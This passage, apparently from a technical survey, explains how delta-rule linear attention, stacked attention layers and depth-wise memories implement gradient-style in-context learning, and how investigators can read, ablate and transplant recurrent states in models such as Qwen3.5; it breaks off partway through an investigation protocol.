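A test token with query q attends to the examples (but not to itself) and accumulates what it reads in each layer. Apart from its sign, the total is Sq, with S = Σ u_i k_iᵀ. Here u_i is the sum of the errors that token i held on entering each layer so far. These accumulated writes are v after one layer, v − Lv after two, and v − Lv + L²v after three, so each layer updates them by the rule

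u ← v − Lu

The writes stop changing when u = v − Lu, which for a single token means

u_j = v_j − Σ_{i<j} u_i (k_iᵀk_j) = v_j − S_{j−1}k_j

This is the delta rule's write with β = 1. For a text of T tokens, the stack reaches it after at most T layers. The first token has no earlier keys, so its write is correct after one layer. The second token's write depends only on the first, so it is correct after two layers. In the same way, token t's write is correct after t layers.

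In the two-pair example, with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and values 1 and 2, the only nonzero entry of L is 0.6. After one layer the writes are 1 and 2, which give the state of linear attention, (2.2, 1.6). After two layers the second write is 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, and the state is

(1, 0) + 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.84, 1.12)

This is DeltaNet's final state. Two layers without the mask give (0.64, 1.12), the result of two batch steps.

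Using T layers is impractical for a long text, and a shorter stack can be badly wrong. If a text repeats one key-value pair eight times, the delta rule stores the value v the first time and changes nothing afterwards. Stacks of one to eight layers return 8, −20, 36, −34, 22, −6, 2 and 1 times v, respectively. A small enough step size prevents these swings, but then the error shrinks gradually and never reaches zero. When keys overlap little, a few layers are enough, because each further layer contributes a higher power of L.

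The derivation also assumes that every layer uses the same keys. In a trained network, each layer computes new keys from the residual stream, so the result shows what a stack can do but doesn't establish that trained stacks generally do it.

Lai and colleagues put the second round of correction inside a single layer, which they call Residual Linear Attention. If the gates and the limit on error size are removed, the layer's second state contains exactly the writes v − Lv, so in the example it equals (1.84, 1.12). The layer's output also includes the output of the first state as it was before the current token, so it differs from the output of a two-layer stack. Adding the second state improved perplexity in models with 1.5 billion parameters.

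### The equations behind DeltaNet's parallel training

The fixed point is also the starting point for training DeltaNet quickly. With write strengths, the writes satisfy

u_j = β_j (v_j − Σ_{i<j} u_i (k_iᵀk_j))

or, with B for the diagonal matrix of write strengths,

(I + BL) u = Bv

Yang and colleagues call the u_j "pseudo" values because a layer that has them can run ordinary linear attention with u_j in place of v_j. The matrix I + BL has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, so the equations can be solved from the top down, first for u_1, then for u_2, and so on. This method, called forward substitution, takes DeltaNet's token steps in order without forming the state matrix. The stack of layers instead updates all the unknowns at once and repeats, a method called Jacobi iteration. When every β is one, token steps and layer steps are two ways of solving the same equations.

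Neither method suits a whole text at once. Forward substitution is sequential, and its work grows with the square of the text's length. Computing the inverse of I + BL directly takes work that grows with the cube. Yang and colleagues therefore solve the equations chunk by chunk. The complication is that the writes in a chunk depend on S_0, the state left by the previous chunk. But they depend on it linearly:

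u_j = a_j − S_0 w_j,  with (I + BL) a = Bv and (I + BL) w = Bk

where L, B and the vectors cover only the tokens in the chunk. Neither a nor w involves S_0, so all the chunks can solve their equations at the same time. Only a few matrix products then have to wait for the previous chunk. With 4,096 tokens and chunks of 64, the sequential part shrinks from 4,096 token updates to 64 chunk updates.

### The cost of the causal mask

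Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, proved the result about stacks for keys of any norm. With a suitable step size inside the layers, a causal stack converges to online gradient descent with step size 1/‖k_j‖², which removes the whole error on the current example. The layers' step size affects how fast the stack converges but not what it converges to, so this construction never converges to a DeltaNet with smaller write strengths.

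They compared causal models with prefix models, in which all the examples can attend to one another and only the tokens after them are causally masked. A prefix model with the same layer structure as the causal one takes ordinary batch gradient descent steps and converges to the least-squares solution.

The errors stored at the example tokens shrink to zero in both kinds of stack. In a prefix model, this means that a single set of weights fits all the examples as well as possible, while in a causal model it means that each position has its own weights, which fit the example at that position. In the two-pair example, the weights at the first token are (1, 0) and return the correct value of 1 for that token's key. The final weights, (1.84, 1.12), return 1.84 for the same key, although the first token's stored error is zero.

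Ding and colleagues tested the constructed stacks on random linear problems with 40 examples and 16 inputs. The prefix model's error on new inputs fell steadily with depth, while the causal model's stayed above 0.1. Even with unlimited layers, the causal model needed more than 100 examples to bring the error below 0.01. It needed still more examples when the researchers shifted the inputs away from zero, which makes them overlap more.

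They conclude that causal models may never reach the optimum, however many examples the models receive, because the online steps do not shrink. This applies mainly when the targets are noisy, because a full step fits the noise in the latest example along with the signal. Their own targets had no noise, and the causal model eventually converged when the inputs were centred on zero.

A stack with a causal mask can still solve least squares. The bias arises because the stack revises the errors stored at the examples, and each example's revision can use only what came before it. The layers in Proposition 2 of von Oswald and colleagues avoid this by correcting the input at the predicting position, which can attend to every earlier example. For the same two pairs and the same query, a causal stack can therefore end at 1.84 if its layers correct the values, or at 1 if they correct the query.

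Ding and colleagues also trained standard 24-layer softmax transformers, including a version that reused the same weights in every layer. The table gives the mean squared error on new inputs for the regression tasks and the percentage of wrong answers for classification.

| Task | Shared weights, prefix | Shared weights, causal | Separate weights, prefix | Separate weights, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
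| Linear regression | 0.0086 | 0.19 | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
| Nonlinear regression | 0.00015 | 0.0027 | 0.00009 | 0.0029 |
| Three-way classification | 24.1 | 27.0 | 27.6 | 32.1 |

Prefix models did better throughout. With shared weights, the causal transformer reached 0.19 on linear regression, close to where the constructed stack stopped improving on the same kind of problem. But with separate weights it reached 0.016, well below the level where a stack of this type should stop improving in theory. Training evidently produced a better method, possibly one closer to Proposition 2, though the experiment cannot identify it.

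The language-model results also favor the prefix mask, but they are weaker evidence about gradient descent. Ding and colleagues trained T5 models of three sizes with each type of mask. At the largest size, the prefix model scored 39.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the causal model scored 30.5%. Reading a prompt in both directions could help a model in many ways besides improving its regression on the worked examples.

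### One exact layer against a stack

A better learner along the tokens can also replace several layers. On simulated linear systems, von Oswald and colleagues compared stacks of linear attention layers with their mesa-layer, which solves the least-squares problem exactly. A single mesa-layer did far better than a single linear attention layer, and six linear attention layers came close to the mesa-layer's error without matching it. Proposition 2 predicts this result, since a finite stack only approximates the exact solution.

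In those experiments each token already contained the previous observation. For ordinary tokens, the researchers put one mesa-layer after one softmax layer, which can pair each token with the one before it. They trained this two-layer network on linear, partly hidden linear and nonlinear systems, and compared it with seven-layer softmax transformers. The two-layer network performed best of the models they tested, though the softmax transformers approached its error as they got deeper. Networks made only of mesa-layers generally did worse than this combination, so a network with a better solver still has to build the right pairs.

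These tasks favour the mesa-layer because they consist almost entirely of fitting a linear model to past observations. In language models, the comparison of MesaNet with DeltaNet showed much smaller gains from the exact solver. These small gains suggest that the layers of a language model mostly do something other than repeat steps towards one least-squares solution, since otherwise making that solution available in every layer should have helped more.

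### Memories that run over the layers

The methods described so far all use pairs from the text as their data, even when their steps are layers. Researchers have recently applied the same update rules to the outputs of a network's own layers instead. Each token then has its own memory, which changes as the token passes up through the network. Other tokens influence that memory only through information the attention layers have already brought in.

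Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, start from a limitation of the residual stream, which is that layers can only add to it. If the stream holds 3 in some direction and a later layer needs it to be 1, the layer has to work out that the current value is 3 and output −2. Deep Delta Learning builds that comparison into the update. For an ordinary residual stream x_ℓ,

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + β_ℓ (v_ℓ − k_ℓᵀx_ℓ) k_ℓ

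The direction k_ℓ is the attention or feed-forward block's output, scaled to length one. Two small added components compute the target v_ℓ, which is a single number, and the write strength β_ℓ, which lies between 0 and 2. A wider version stores four numbers per feature instead of one. This makes the stream a matrix, and the update is then the same as DeltaNet's, except that it runs across layers instead of tokens.

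With k_ℓ and v_ℓ held fixed, the Deep Delta Learning update is a gradient step on ½(k_ℓᵀx − v_ℓ)². But the network computes k_ℓ and v_ℓ from x_ℓ, so changing x_ℓ also changes the loss function. In DeltaNet, the keys and values come from the token's vector and not from the state, so updating the state leaves the loss function unchanged. The Deep Delta Learning update is therefore a gradient step in a weaker sense than DeltaNet's.

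Zhang and colleagues trained models with 124 million and 354 million parameters, once each, on 49 billion tokens. The narrow version lowered the next-token loss only slightly, from 2.854 to 2.848 in the smaller model and from 2.605 to 2.604 in the larger one. The best wide versions reached 2.830 and 2.576. To test whether the correction mattered, the researchers removed the subtracted term k_ℓᵀx_ℓ from the smaller model and trained it again.

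| Model | Next-token loss | Average accuracy, one example given (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 2.854 | 48.6 |
| Narrow delta rule | 2.848 | 48.7 |
| Narrow, without correction | 2.861 | 47.4 |
| Wide delta rule | 2.833 | 49.3 |
| Wide, without correction | 2.841 | 47.2 |

The correction lowered the loss in both versions. In the wide version, though, nearly two-thirds of the improvement over an ordinary stream remained without the correction, so that part came from other changes, such as the wider stream. Accuracy was lower than the ordinary model's, but the models are small and the differences modest.

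Instead of correcting the stream, a network can keep every layer's output and choose among them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace the running sum with softmax attention over depth. The input to layer ℓ is a weighted average of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers:

a_ℓ = Σ_{i<ℓ} α_{ℓi} v_i,  with α_{ℓi} proportional to exp(q_ℓᵀ normalize(v_i))

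The query q_ℓ is a learned vector that is the same for every token, but the attention weights still vary between tokens because the layer outputs do. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that each layer output serves as both key and value, so the same vector determines how much attention the output receives and what it contributes. This design is a memory over depth but not an optimizer, because, like softmax attention over tokens, it has no state that improves step by step.

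A version that uses less memory groups the layers into blocks and stores one sum per block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on another language model, reports that it lowered loss by about 0.017 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised scores on a test of school mathematics by 4.9 points.

It matters whether such a memory stores what each layer added or the running total. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that running totals from neighbouring layers are so alike that attention can hardly distinguish them. In the deeper layers of a 28-layer model, the largest attention weight was about 0.2 when the memory stored running totals and 0.6 when it stored each layer's contribution. Their version of Attention Residuals, which stored running totals, did worse than an ordinary transformer at 1 billion and 7.6 billion parameters.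 The original design stores layer outputs, so this result is not evidence against it. Their own design also keeps the ordinary residual stream and adds the retrieved content to it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what the memory stores.

### Least squares over depth

González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, carry the analogy furthest. They describe the residual stream, Attention Residuals and similar designs as memories that layers read from and write to, and then choose the memory by solving a regression problem. In their Linear Depth Memory, each token has a matrix M_ℓ in addition to its ordinary residual stream. Before layer ℓ, the network computes a query from the stream and adds what the matrix returns:

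input to layer ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} + M_{ℓ−1} q_{ℓ−1}

After the layer has produced its output v_ℓ, the network adds it to the stream as usual, computes a key k_ℓ from the result, and stores v_ℓ under that key. In its simplest form, M_ℓ is the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the layers so far, Σ_{i≤ℓ} ‖v_i − Mk_i‖², plus a penalty on large entries. The full version also has a forgetting factor λ_ℓ and an importance weight ω_ℓ. Write k̄_ℓ and v̄_ℓ for the key and value multiplied by √ω_ℓ. The recursion is

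g_ℓ = P_{ℓ−1}k̄_ℓ / (λ_ℓ + k̄_ℓᵀP_{ℓ−1}k̄_ℓ)

M_ℓ = M_{ℓ−1} + (v̄_ℓ − M_{ℓ−1}k̄_ℓ) g_ℓᵀ

P_ℓ = (P_{ℓ−1} − g_ℓ k̄_ℓᵀP_{ℓ−1}) / λ_ℓ

starting from a zero matrix for M and, in their experiments, the identity matrix for P. With λ and ω equal to one, this is the mesa-layer's recursion, with layers in place of tokens. P_ℓ keeps track of which key directions earlier layers have already used, and g_ℓ is the direction of the write.

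The two-pair example can illustrate a pass through the recursion if the pairs now stand for the outputs of two successive layers and λ = ω = 1. The first layer gives g = (0.5, 0), so M becomes (0.5, 0). For the second key, M returns 0.3, an error of 1.7. The second layer gives the direction g = (0.165, 0.440), and M becomes about (0.78, 0.75). M now returns 0.78 for the first key and 1.07 for the second, where the stored values were 1 and 2. The solution is exact for a problem that includes a penalty as strong as one whole pair, and this penalty shrinks the returned values. A learned gain on the reads can compensate for the shrinkage.

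González-Martínez and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens and 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, choosing the learning rate separately for each design. The depth memory added about 1% to the parameter count. Hyper-connections, one of the alternatives in the table, keep several residual streams and mix them at every layer. The table shows perplexity on held-out text.

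| Design | 400 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 12.73 | 9.48 |
| Attention Residuals, in blocks | 12.12 | 9.26 |
| Hyper-connections, stabilized version | 12.23 | 9.25 |
| Linear Depth Memory | 12.08 | 9.15 |

All three alternatives clearly improved on the ordinary stream and differed much less from one another. At 1.5 billion parameters, Linear Depth Memory narrowly had the highest average accuracy on a set of standard tests (59.71%, against 59.68% for hyper-connections). At 400 million, it came second.

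To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers changed them one at a time in models with 400 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens.

| Change to Linear Depth Memory | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Delta rule in place of the exact solver | +0.06 |
| Plain additive writes in place of the exact solver | +0.07 |
| No forgetting | −0.01 |
| One fixed query per layer | +0.19 |
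| Store the running total instead of the layer's output | +0.33 |
| No depth memory | +0.78 |
| Layers read only the memory, not the residual stream | +1.88 |

Plain additive writes, which amount to linear attention over depth, provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. The delta rule is only 0.01 better, a difference too small to mean much. What the memory stores and how the network addresses it matter more than how accurately the memory solves the regression. This weakens the case for attributing the improvement to optimization over depth, since most of the improvement remains when the memory corrects no errors.

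It is surprising that correction has such a small effect, because the keys in the main model have only eight entries, so the outputs of more than eight layers must overlap. The reason may be that layers always come in the same order, so outer training can arrange the keys and queries to limit the harm from overlaps, whereas in a text any pair may follow any other. The experiment did not test this explanation.

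### Shared operators and unequal costs

The exact solver is practical over depth because a transformer already computes its layers one after another. Within a layer, it can process all tokens at once during training, since the whole text is available in advance, and this parallelism makes training on large amounts of text feasible. A recursion from token to token breaks it. Designers of token memories therefore look for updates that can be reorganized to run on parallel hardware, such as DeltaNet's chunked equations or MesaNet's repeated matrix products.

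Layers already have to run in order because each one needs the previous layer's output, so a recursion over layers fits into that order. Each token has its own depth memory, so all the tokens can update theirs at the same time during training and when the model reads a prompt. When the model generates text, it also has to process tokens one at a time.

A token memory may have to last through many thousands of updates, while a depth memory receives one per attention or feed-forward block and is reset at the next token. The mesa-layer's problem with forgetting therefore has much less time to build up over depth, and the ablation suggests that forgetting is unnecessary there anyway.

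A sequential update that fits the order of the layers can still be inefficient in other ways. Zhang (2026) argues in *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* that the same operators work across tokens and across layers but require different computing resources. A token's vectors at successive layers form a sequence. Attention over the last K of these vectors is the same operation as attention over the last K tokens, except that the index counts layers instead of tokens. Zhang calls this a duality.

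Attention over recent tokens and attention over a token's own earlier layers are equivalent only in their formula. One cannot simply replace the other, because the first gives a token access to its neighbours and the second gives it access to its own earlier states.

Zhang argues that software and hardware for large models already handle attention over recent tokens well, while attention over depth needs an additional store of layer outputs for every token. If a model's layers are spread over several machines, the machines must also send each other those outputs or recompute them. Zhang therefore recommends using short-range attention on the token axis and improving the residual stream with Deep Delta Learning, of which Zhang is the first author.

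Luo and colleagues found that, at 1 billion parameters, attending to every layer's contribution cut training speed from 108,000 to 34,000 tokens per second and raised peak memory per processor from 22.5 to 77.7 gigabytes. When they stored one sum per block instead, training ran at 86,000 tokens per second with a peak of 28.4 gigabytes, and perplexity rose only from 29.13 to 29.19.

Linear Depth Memory reduces the storage in a different way. Computing gradients normally requires the intermediate states, but these can be recovered by running the recursion backwards, since M_{ℓ−1} = M_ℓ − (v̄_ℓ − M_{ℓ−1}k̄_ℓ) g_ℓᵀ. During the forward pass, the software saves the error in brackets, g_ℓ and other small quantities, then uses them to recover the earlier matrices one by one, starting from the last. It also updates the matrix only once every four layers and adds the missing terms whenever a layer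 reads from it, much as DeltaNet's chunked algorithm does for tokens. González-Martínez and colleagues tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and it ran faster than full attention over depth in every setting they tried.

A single layer can also attend across tokens and layers at once. In *Mixture-of-Depths Attention* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), each token attends to earlier tokens at the current layer and to its own keys and values from earlier layers, with a single softmax over both. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, this lowered average perplexity on ten text datasets by 0.2 and required 3.7% more arithmetic. With a special memory layout, the attention operation ran at 97.3% of the speed of a standard fast implementation on texts of about 64,000 tokens. The extra time needed for attention over depth therefore depends a good deal on how engineers arrange the stored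 data.

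## What each reading lets an investigator see and test

In a trained delta-rule layer, each token is a gradient descent step, and an investigator can print the matrix being optimized at every token. If the layers are the steps instead, the investigator has to infer the implicit model from how the activations change from layer to layer.

### Reading a stored matrix

For a Gated DeltaNet layer, an investigator can record the following at each token without training a probe.

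| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | α_t S_{t−1}k_t | What the layer already returns for the new key, after forgetting |
| Error | v_t − α_t S_{t−1}k_t | How far the prediction is from the new value |
| Write strength | β_t | The share of the error that the layer corrects, if the key has length one |
| Forgetting gate | α_t | The share of the old state that the layer keeps |
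| State | S_t | What the layer can return for any query |

*Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains that each layer in Qwen3.5 carries forward both the state and a short history of recent features for its convolution. Anyone who saves a state to replay or transplant it should save this history too.

An investigator can also read the state with new queries. In the two-pair example, the state is (1.84, 1.12). The query (1, 0) returns 1.84, but it would return the same value if the state were (1.84, 0) or (1.84, 5). Only a query in a second direction can distinguish these states. *ReaDy* (2026) proves that, in general, a set of recorded reads determines the answer to a new query only if that query is a weighted sum of the recorded ones. The reads that a model makes on its own may therefore reveal only part of its state.

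Reading a memory with its own stored keys can separate failures of storage from failures of retrieval. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) applies this test to models that had failed to learn a recall task, answering only about 3% to 14% of questions correctly. When the memory was read with the right key, a linear decoder identified the stored value from the output 52.3% of the time, compared with about 5% when it was read with the key of another pair. The memory therefore held much of the information, but the models had not learned to retrieve it. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) instead attributes a recall failure in Mamba to storage, because the target was harder to decode from the state with probes in the version of the task where the model did worse.

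A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds something, because the model may still depend on a state that the probe cannot decode. In *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026), linear probes could not accurately recover stored values from a model's raw states. But setting the first memory block's state to zero before the question reduced the model's accuracy to between 0.02% and 3.4%, while doing the same to the second block left it above 99%.

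Because the update rule is known, an investigator can also switch off one of its terms. Zhang and colleagues, who designed KDA+, did this to explain why Gated DeltaNet-2 sometimes fails in training. They replayed a real text and set all writes after the first 64 tokens to zero, leaving the keys and gates unchanged. The states of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention shrank, but that of Gated DeltaNet-2 kept growing, so the fault lay in how it erases rather than in what it writes. Monitoring the loss can miss this problem, since one run finished training with a finite loss even though an entry of its state had reached about 3 × 10³⁶.

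Single entries of the state matrix are hard to interpret. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) shows that applying the same rotation to all the keys and queries of a Gated DeltaNet layer changes the entries of the state but leaves every output unchanged. The rotation also preserves the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix responds along a set of perpendicular directions. Several studies therefore describe states by their rank, roughly the number of directions in which they respond at all.

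### Low-rank and high-rank heads

Each write adds a single key-value product, so it can raise the rank by at most one. The rank cannot exceed the number of entries in a key, which is 128 in Qwen3-Next. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, measured the rank by counting the singular values larger than one ten-thousandth of the largest. It approached 128 in about half of Qwen3-Next's linear-attention heads and stayed far below it in the rest. The same heads had high or low rank throughout a text and across prose, code and mathematics. Only artificial inputs that repeated the same characters or numbers disturbed this pattern.

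They then removed each group of heads from two versions of the model, one trained to follow instructions (Instruct) and one trained to reason at length before answering (Thinking). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a needle-in-a-haystack test and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Version | Heads removed | Needle | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None | 93.8 | 75.0 | 100.0 |
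| Instruct | High-rank | 90.6 | 68.8 | 96.9 |
| Instruct | Low-rank | 46.9 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Thinking | None | 90.6 | 78.1 | 96.9 |
| Thinking | High-rank | 62.5 | 65.6 | 90.6 |
| Thinking | Low-rank | 43.8 | 25.0 | 75.0 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the high-rank heads are largely redundant. That roughly fits the Instruct version but not the Thinking version, whose needle score fell by 28 points. Every score in the table is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests 32 questions per test. If so, removing the high-rank heads lowered the needle score by one question in the Instruct version and nine in the Thinking version. Removing the low-rank heads does large damage in both versions, though the comparison lacks a control that removes the same number of heads at random.

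They explain this by saying that high-rank heads store everything, while low-rank heads keep a clean record of what matters. A simpler possibility is that low-rank heads forget quickly. Suppose a head halves its state at every token and writes equally strong pairs with orthogonal keys and orthogonal values. Any write more than 13 tokens old is then less than one ten-thousandth as strong as the latest, so the measured rank is 14 however long the text is. Sun and colleagues' theory for the stable ranks assumes purely additive writes, but Qwen3-Next's layers have forgetting gates. Recording α_t for each head would show whether the gates explain the split.

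Nazari and Rusch instead interpret low rank as a sign of wasted capacity. They also measure rank differently, dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square. A state with one singular value of 10 and 127 of 0.1 has a rank of 128 by the first measure and about 1.01 by theirs.

They prove that a low value of their measure can make reading unreliable. If the value is 2 out of a possible 128, a small relative error in the query grows at least eightfold in the output in the worst case. This happens when the query lies in a direction to which the state responds weakly and the error lies in one to which it responds strongly. The proof does not establish whether a trained model makes such queries.

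One experiment tested how much of the state models need by removing half the entries of every key and query, which halves the state, and then briefly fine-tuning the models. In a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard tests fell only from 59.4% to 58.0%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 16.8 to 16.3, presumably because of the fine-tuning. Removing entries at random instead of by rank analysis gave 57.8% accuracy, so the analysis did little to identify which entries the model needed.

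Recall fell much more, from 81.3% to 61.9% for the same model on needle tests of 4,000 tokens, so the model was using capacity that had looked idle on ordinary text. Qwen3.5 9B stayed at 100% after the same reduction, probably because its softmax layers can still look up individual tokens. The results are therefore inconsistent on whether a low-rank state is unimportant.

### Write strengths in models that read tables

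Write strengths can be interpreted more directly, because they are the optimizer's step sizes. In *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tables of at most 1,000 rows to classify rows after reading other rows with their labels. DeltaNet and its gated version were the best of the linear layers on tables of that size, but DeltaNet's predictions got worse on tables more than about two to four times as long.

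The state might have been too small, or the updates might have failed to find good values for it. To find out, the researchers froze the network and used gradient descent to fit only its states to a table of 128,000 rows. With those states, the network outperformed even their softmax model. So a good state existed, but the delta rule had not reached it. This test is possible only because the state is a separate variable that one can optimize directly.

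They then plotted the write strengths, β_t. The network had learned to lower β_t as it read more rows, but in the deepest layers it did not lower β_t enough beyond the training length. A model trained on longer tables lowered β_t much further. An online learner whose steps stay large keeps fitting the latest examples, as in the causal stacks described earlier. Schnurr and colleagues therefore multiplied β_t by 256/(256 + t), which is about 0.2 at row 1,000 and 0.002 at row 128,000. With this change, the model kept improving beyond the training length and declined only slightly on very long tables.

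On real tables, a standard measure of classification quality rose only from 0.807 to 0.810, compared with 0.817 for softmax attention. Step sizes also don't fully explain the drift, because the direction of the states drifted on long tables even in plain causal linear attention, which has no write strengths to learn, especially in deeper layers. The optimizer reading was still useful here, since it suggested both what to measure and how to change it.

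### Tracing an answer through the memory

A delta-rule layer's output is linear attention over its writes, so an investigator can also list how much each write contributes. In the two-pair example, the first write contributes 1 to the answer for the first key, and the second contributes 0.84.

But the layer had reduced the second write by 0.6 to correct for the first pair. If that subtraction counts against the first pair, the contributions become 0.64 and 1.20. Both ways of counting total 1.84, so an investigator needs a rule for attributing corrections to tokens before saying how much each token contributed.

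*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supplies such a rule. It runs the model twice on a fixed response, once with the original text and once with selected tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence marker. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens, working backwards through every operation, including the memory's predictions, corrections and gates. When both factors of a product change, it splits the effect of their interaction equally between them. For example, if the write strength rises from 0.5 to 1 and the error from 1 to 1.4, the write, which is their product, rises by 0.9, of which 0.6 is assigned to the write strength and 0.3 to the error. In the two-pair example, if masking set both values to zero and changed nothing else, the method would assign 0.64 and 1.20.

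On Qwen3.5-9B, Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with an earlier method, FlashTrace. For 48 questions that required combining facts, they selected each method's top-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the text. DeltaTrace's sentences contained every supporting fact for 95.8% of the questions, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace's. On 9 of 13 tasks, masking tokens in DeltaTrace's order also made the response's score fall faster than masking them in FlashTrace's order.

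The rules guarantee that the contributions add up to the measured difference, so a matching total does not show that the split is correct. A different replacement for the masked tokens could also give different scores. Because Qwen3.5 also contains softmax layers, success on these tests does not show how much of the evidence passed through the recurrent memory.

### What models use the state for

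Outer training doesn't label what the keys and values it produces represent, so a state that stores values under keys need not store names under people or facts under questions. Two studies of Qwen3.5 show that such obvious guesses can be misleading.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-4B two prompts, each with a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. They combined the softmax layers' stored keys and values from the first prompt with the recurrent states from the second, then asked a question. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the dictionary value from the first prompt in the language requested by the second. With only the recurrent states, it could not look up any dictionary value. An investigator who read the recurrent states as a key-value memory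 and expected them to hold the dictionary would have looked in the wrong place.

The recurrent layers nevertheless help with lookup, as Zeng, Feng and Chen found in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026). In Qwen3.5-9B, a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers prepares the query that the next softmax layer uses. The researchers took the block's output at the last token of a prompt asking about one key and inserted it into a prompt asking about another. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases. Transplanting the block's recurrent state also redirected the answer. The state apparently specifies which item to look up, and softmax attention finds that item's value. This may be why removing low-rank heads from Qwen3-Next, which has a similar design, hurt needle retrieval so badly.

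Removing the same block, however, left accuracy at 100% in the main test, because later softmax layers recovered the answer. By contrast, removing the model's first block cut accuracy to 1%, while transplanting its output at the last token had no effect. Removal tests whether a network can still answer correctly without a component, and transplantation tests whether the component can determine the answer. Afendulev and colleagues add that deleting a state can put a model in a condition that never normally occurs, whereas swapping states between two real prompts comes closer to normal operation.

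### Inferring an algorithm across depth

In the reading across layers, there is no stored matrix to swap. Besides using the probes described earlier, investigators have compared layers with the steps of known algorithms and compressed trained weights into short formulas.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests the earlier point that a network may not use what a probe finds. A probe decoded a fact about an agent's task almost perfectly from Qwen3-8B's activations. The researchers then copied activations from one run into another, but only along the probe's direction. This changed the model's output much less than copying along the average difference between matched pairs of runs.

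For each layer, step-matching finds the number of steps of an algorithm that gives predictions most similar to that layer's. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compares transformers with gradient descent and with Newton's method for inverting H, the matrix of input overlaps. The best-matching number of Newton steps grew linearly with depth, while the number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially.

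These two results can describe exactly the same curve. Newton's method improves an estimate P of the inverse by the rule

P ← 2P − PHP

which squares the remaining error, I − HP. A gradient step of size a only multiplies that error by I − aH. If Newton's method starts from P = aI, then k steps of it give the same prediction as 2ᵏ gradient steps. In the two-pair example with a = 1, the predictions after 1, 2, 4 and 8 gradient steps are 2.2, 0.64, 0.87 and 0.98. Newton's method gives the same four numbers after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps. The exponential match is still strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but it does not single out Newton's method, and the paper itself claims only "some second-order method".

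Other algorithms remain possible. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that, at certain weights where the gradient of the training loss is zero, L linear attention layers take L gradient descent steps, each adjusted to the input distribution. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two linear attention layers can carry out one Newton step.

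Sharing weights between layers makes the hypothesis stricter because the same weights must work for every step. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear network that applied one layer repeatedly, and its predictions closely matched GD++. Interpolating between the trained and constructed weights worked for this network, though it had failed for one with five separate layers. Compressing the weights also tests a formula for the whole layer, not only its error curve. But a short formula can still be hard to match to a known algorithm, as it was for the compressed six-layer network.

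An intervention can distinguish algorithms whose output curves are identical. The two pairs from earlier have values 1 and 2, and the query equals the first key. If the examples can attend to one another, a two-layer stack outputs 0.64 whether it corrects the stored errors or the query. The outputs differ if 1 is added to the target part of the first example's vector between the two layers. The stack that corrects errors then outputs 1.64, because its second layer reads the change with the original query (1, 0). The stack that corrects the query outputs 1.28, because its second layer reads the change with the corrected query (0.64, −0.48).

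### The readings side by side

| | Across positions | Across depth | As linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known by design | State, update rule, step size and error at each token | Layer weights and the residual stream | What each token writes and how strongly a query reads it |
| Must be inferred | What the keys and values represent, and what later layers do with the output | The implicit model, its loss, and where the activations hold its errors | Whether it matters that writes depend on earlier content |
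| Decisive intervention | Swap the state or change one write, and predict the new answer | Change one stored error or value between layers, and predict what later layers do | Remove the prediction from the write |
| Typical error | Treating the update formula as proof of what the memory is for | Treating a matching error curve as proof of one algorithm | Treating an exact rewriting as proof that the layer corrects no errors |

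### A protocol for a network with both axes

A hypothetical stack of eight delta-rule layers, without forgetting gates or softmax attention, reads a list that assigns a number to each of many names and later changes some of the numbers. At the end, it must state one name's current number. An investigator could test whether the token steps replace old numbers and whether successive layers reduce interference between names with similar keys.

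1. Write down what each account predicts before looking inside. Suppose a head holds the value a for a name, then receives the value b under the same key, which has length one, with a write strength of 0.8. The delta rule predicts that the head will return 0.2a + 0.8b. If the head did not subtract its prediction, it would return a + 0.8b.

2. Save the state, keys, values, queries and write strengths of every layer at every token, along with any convolution history and the residual stream. Replay the text from these records and check that the model gives the same answers.

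3. Find out which heads hold the numbers. Read each state with the key under which the head stored the name's number, and use the keys of other names as a control. If a decoder fails, set the state to zero before ruling the head out.

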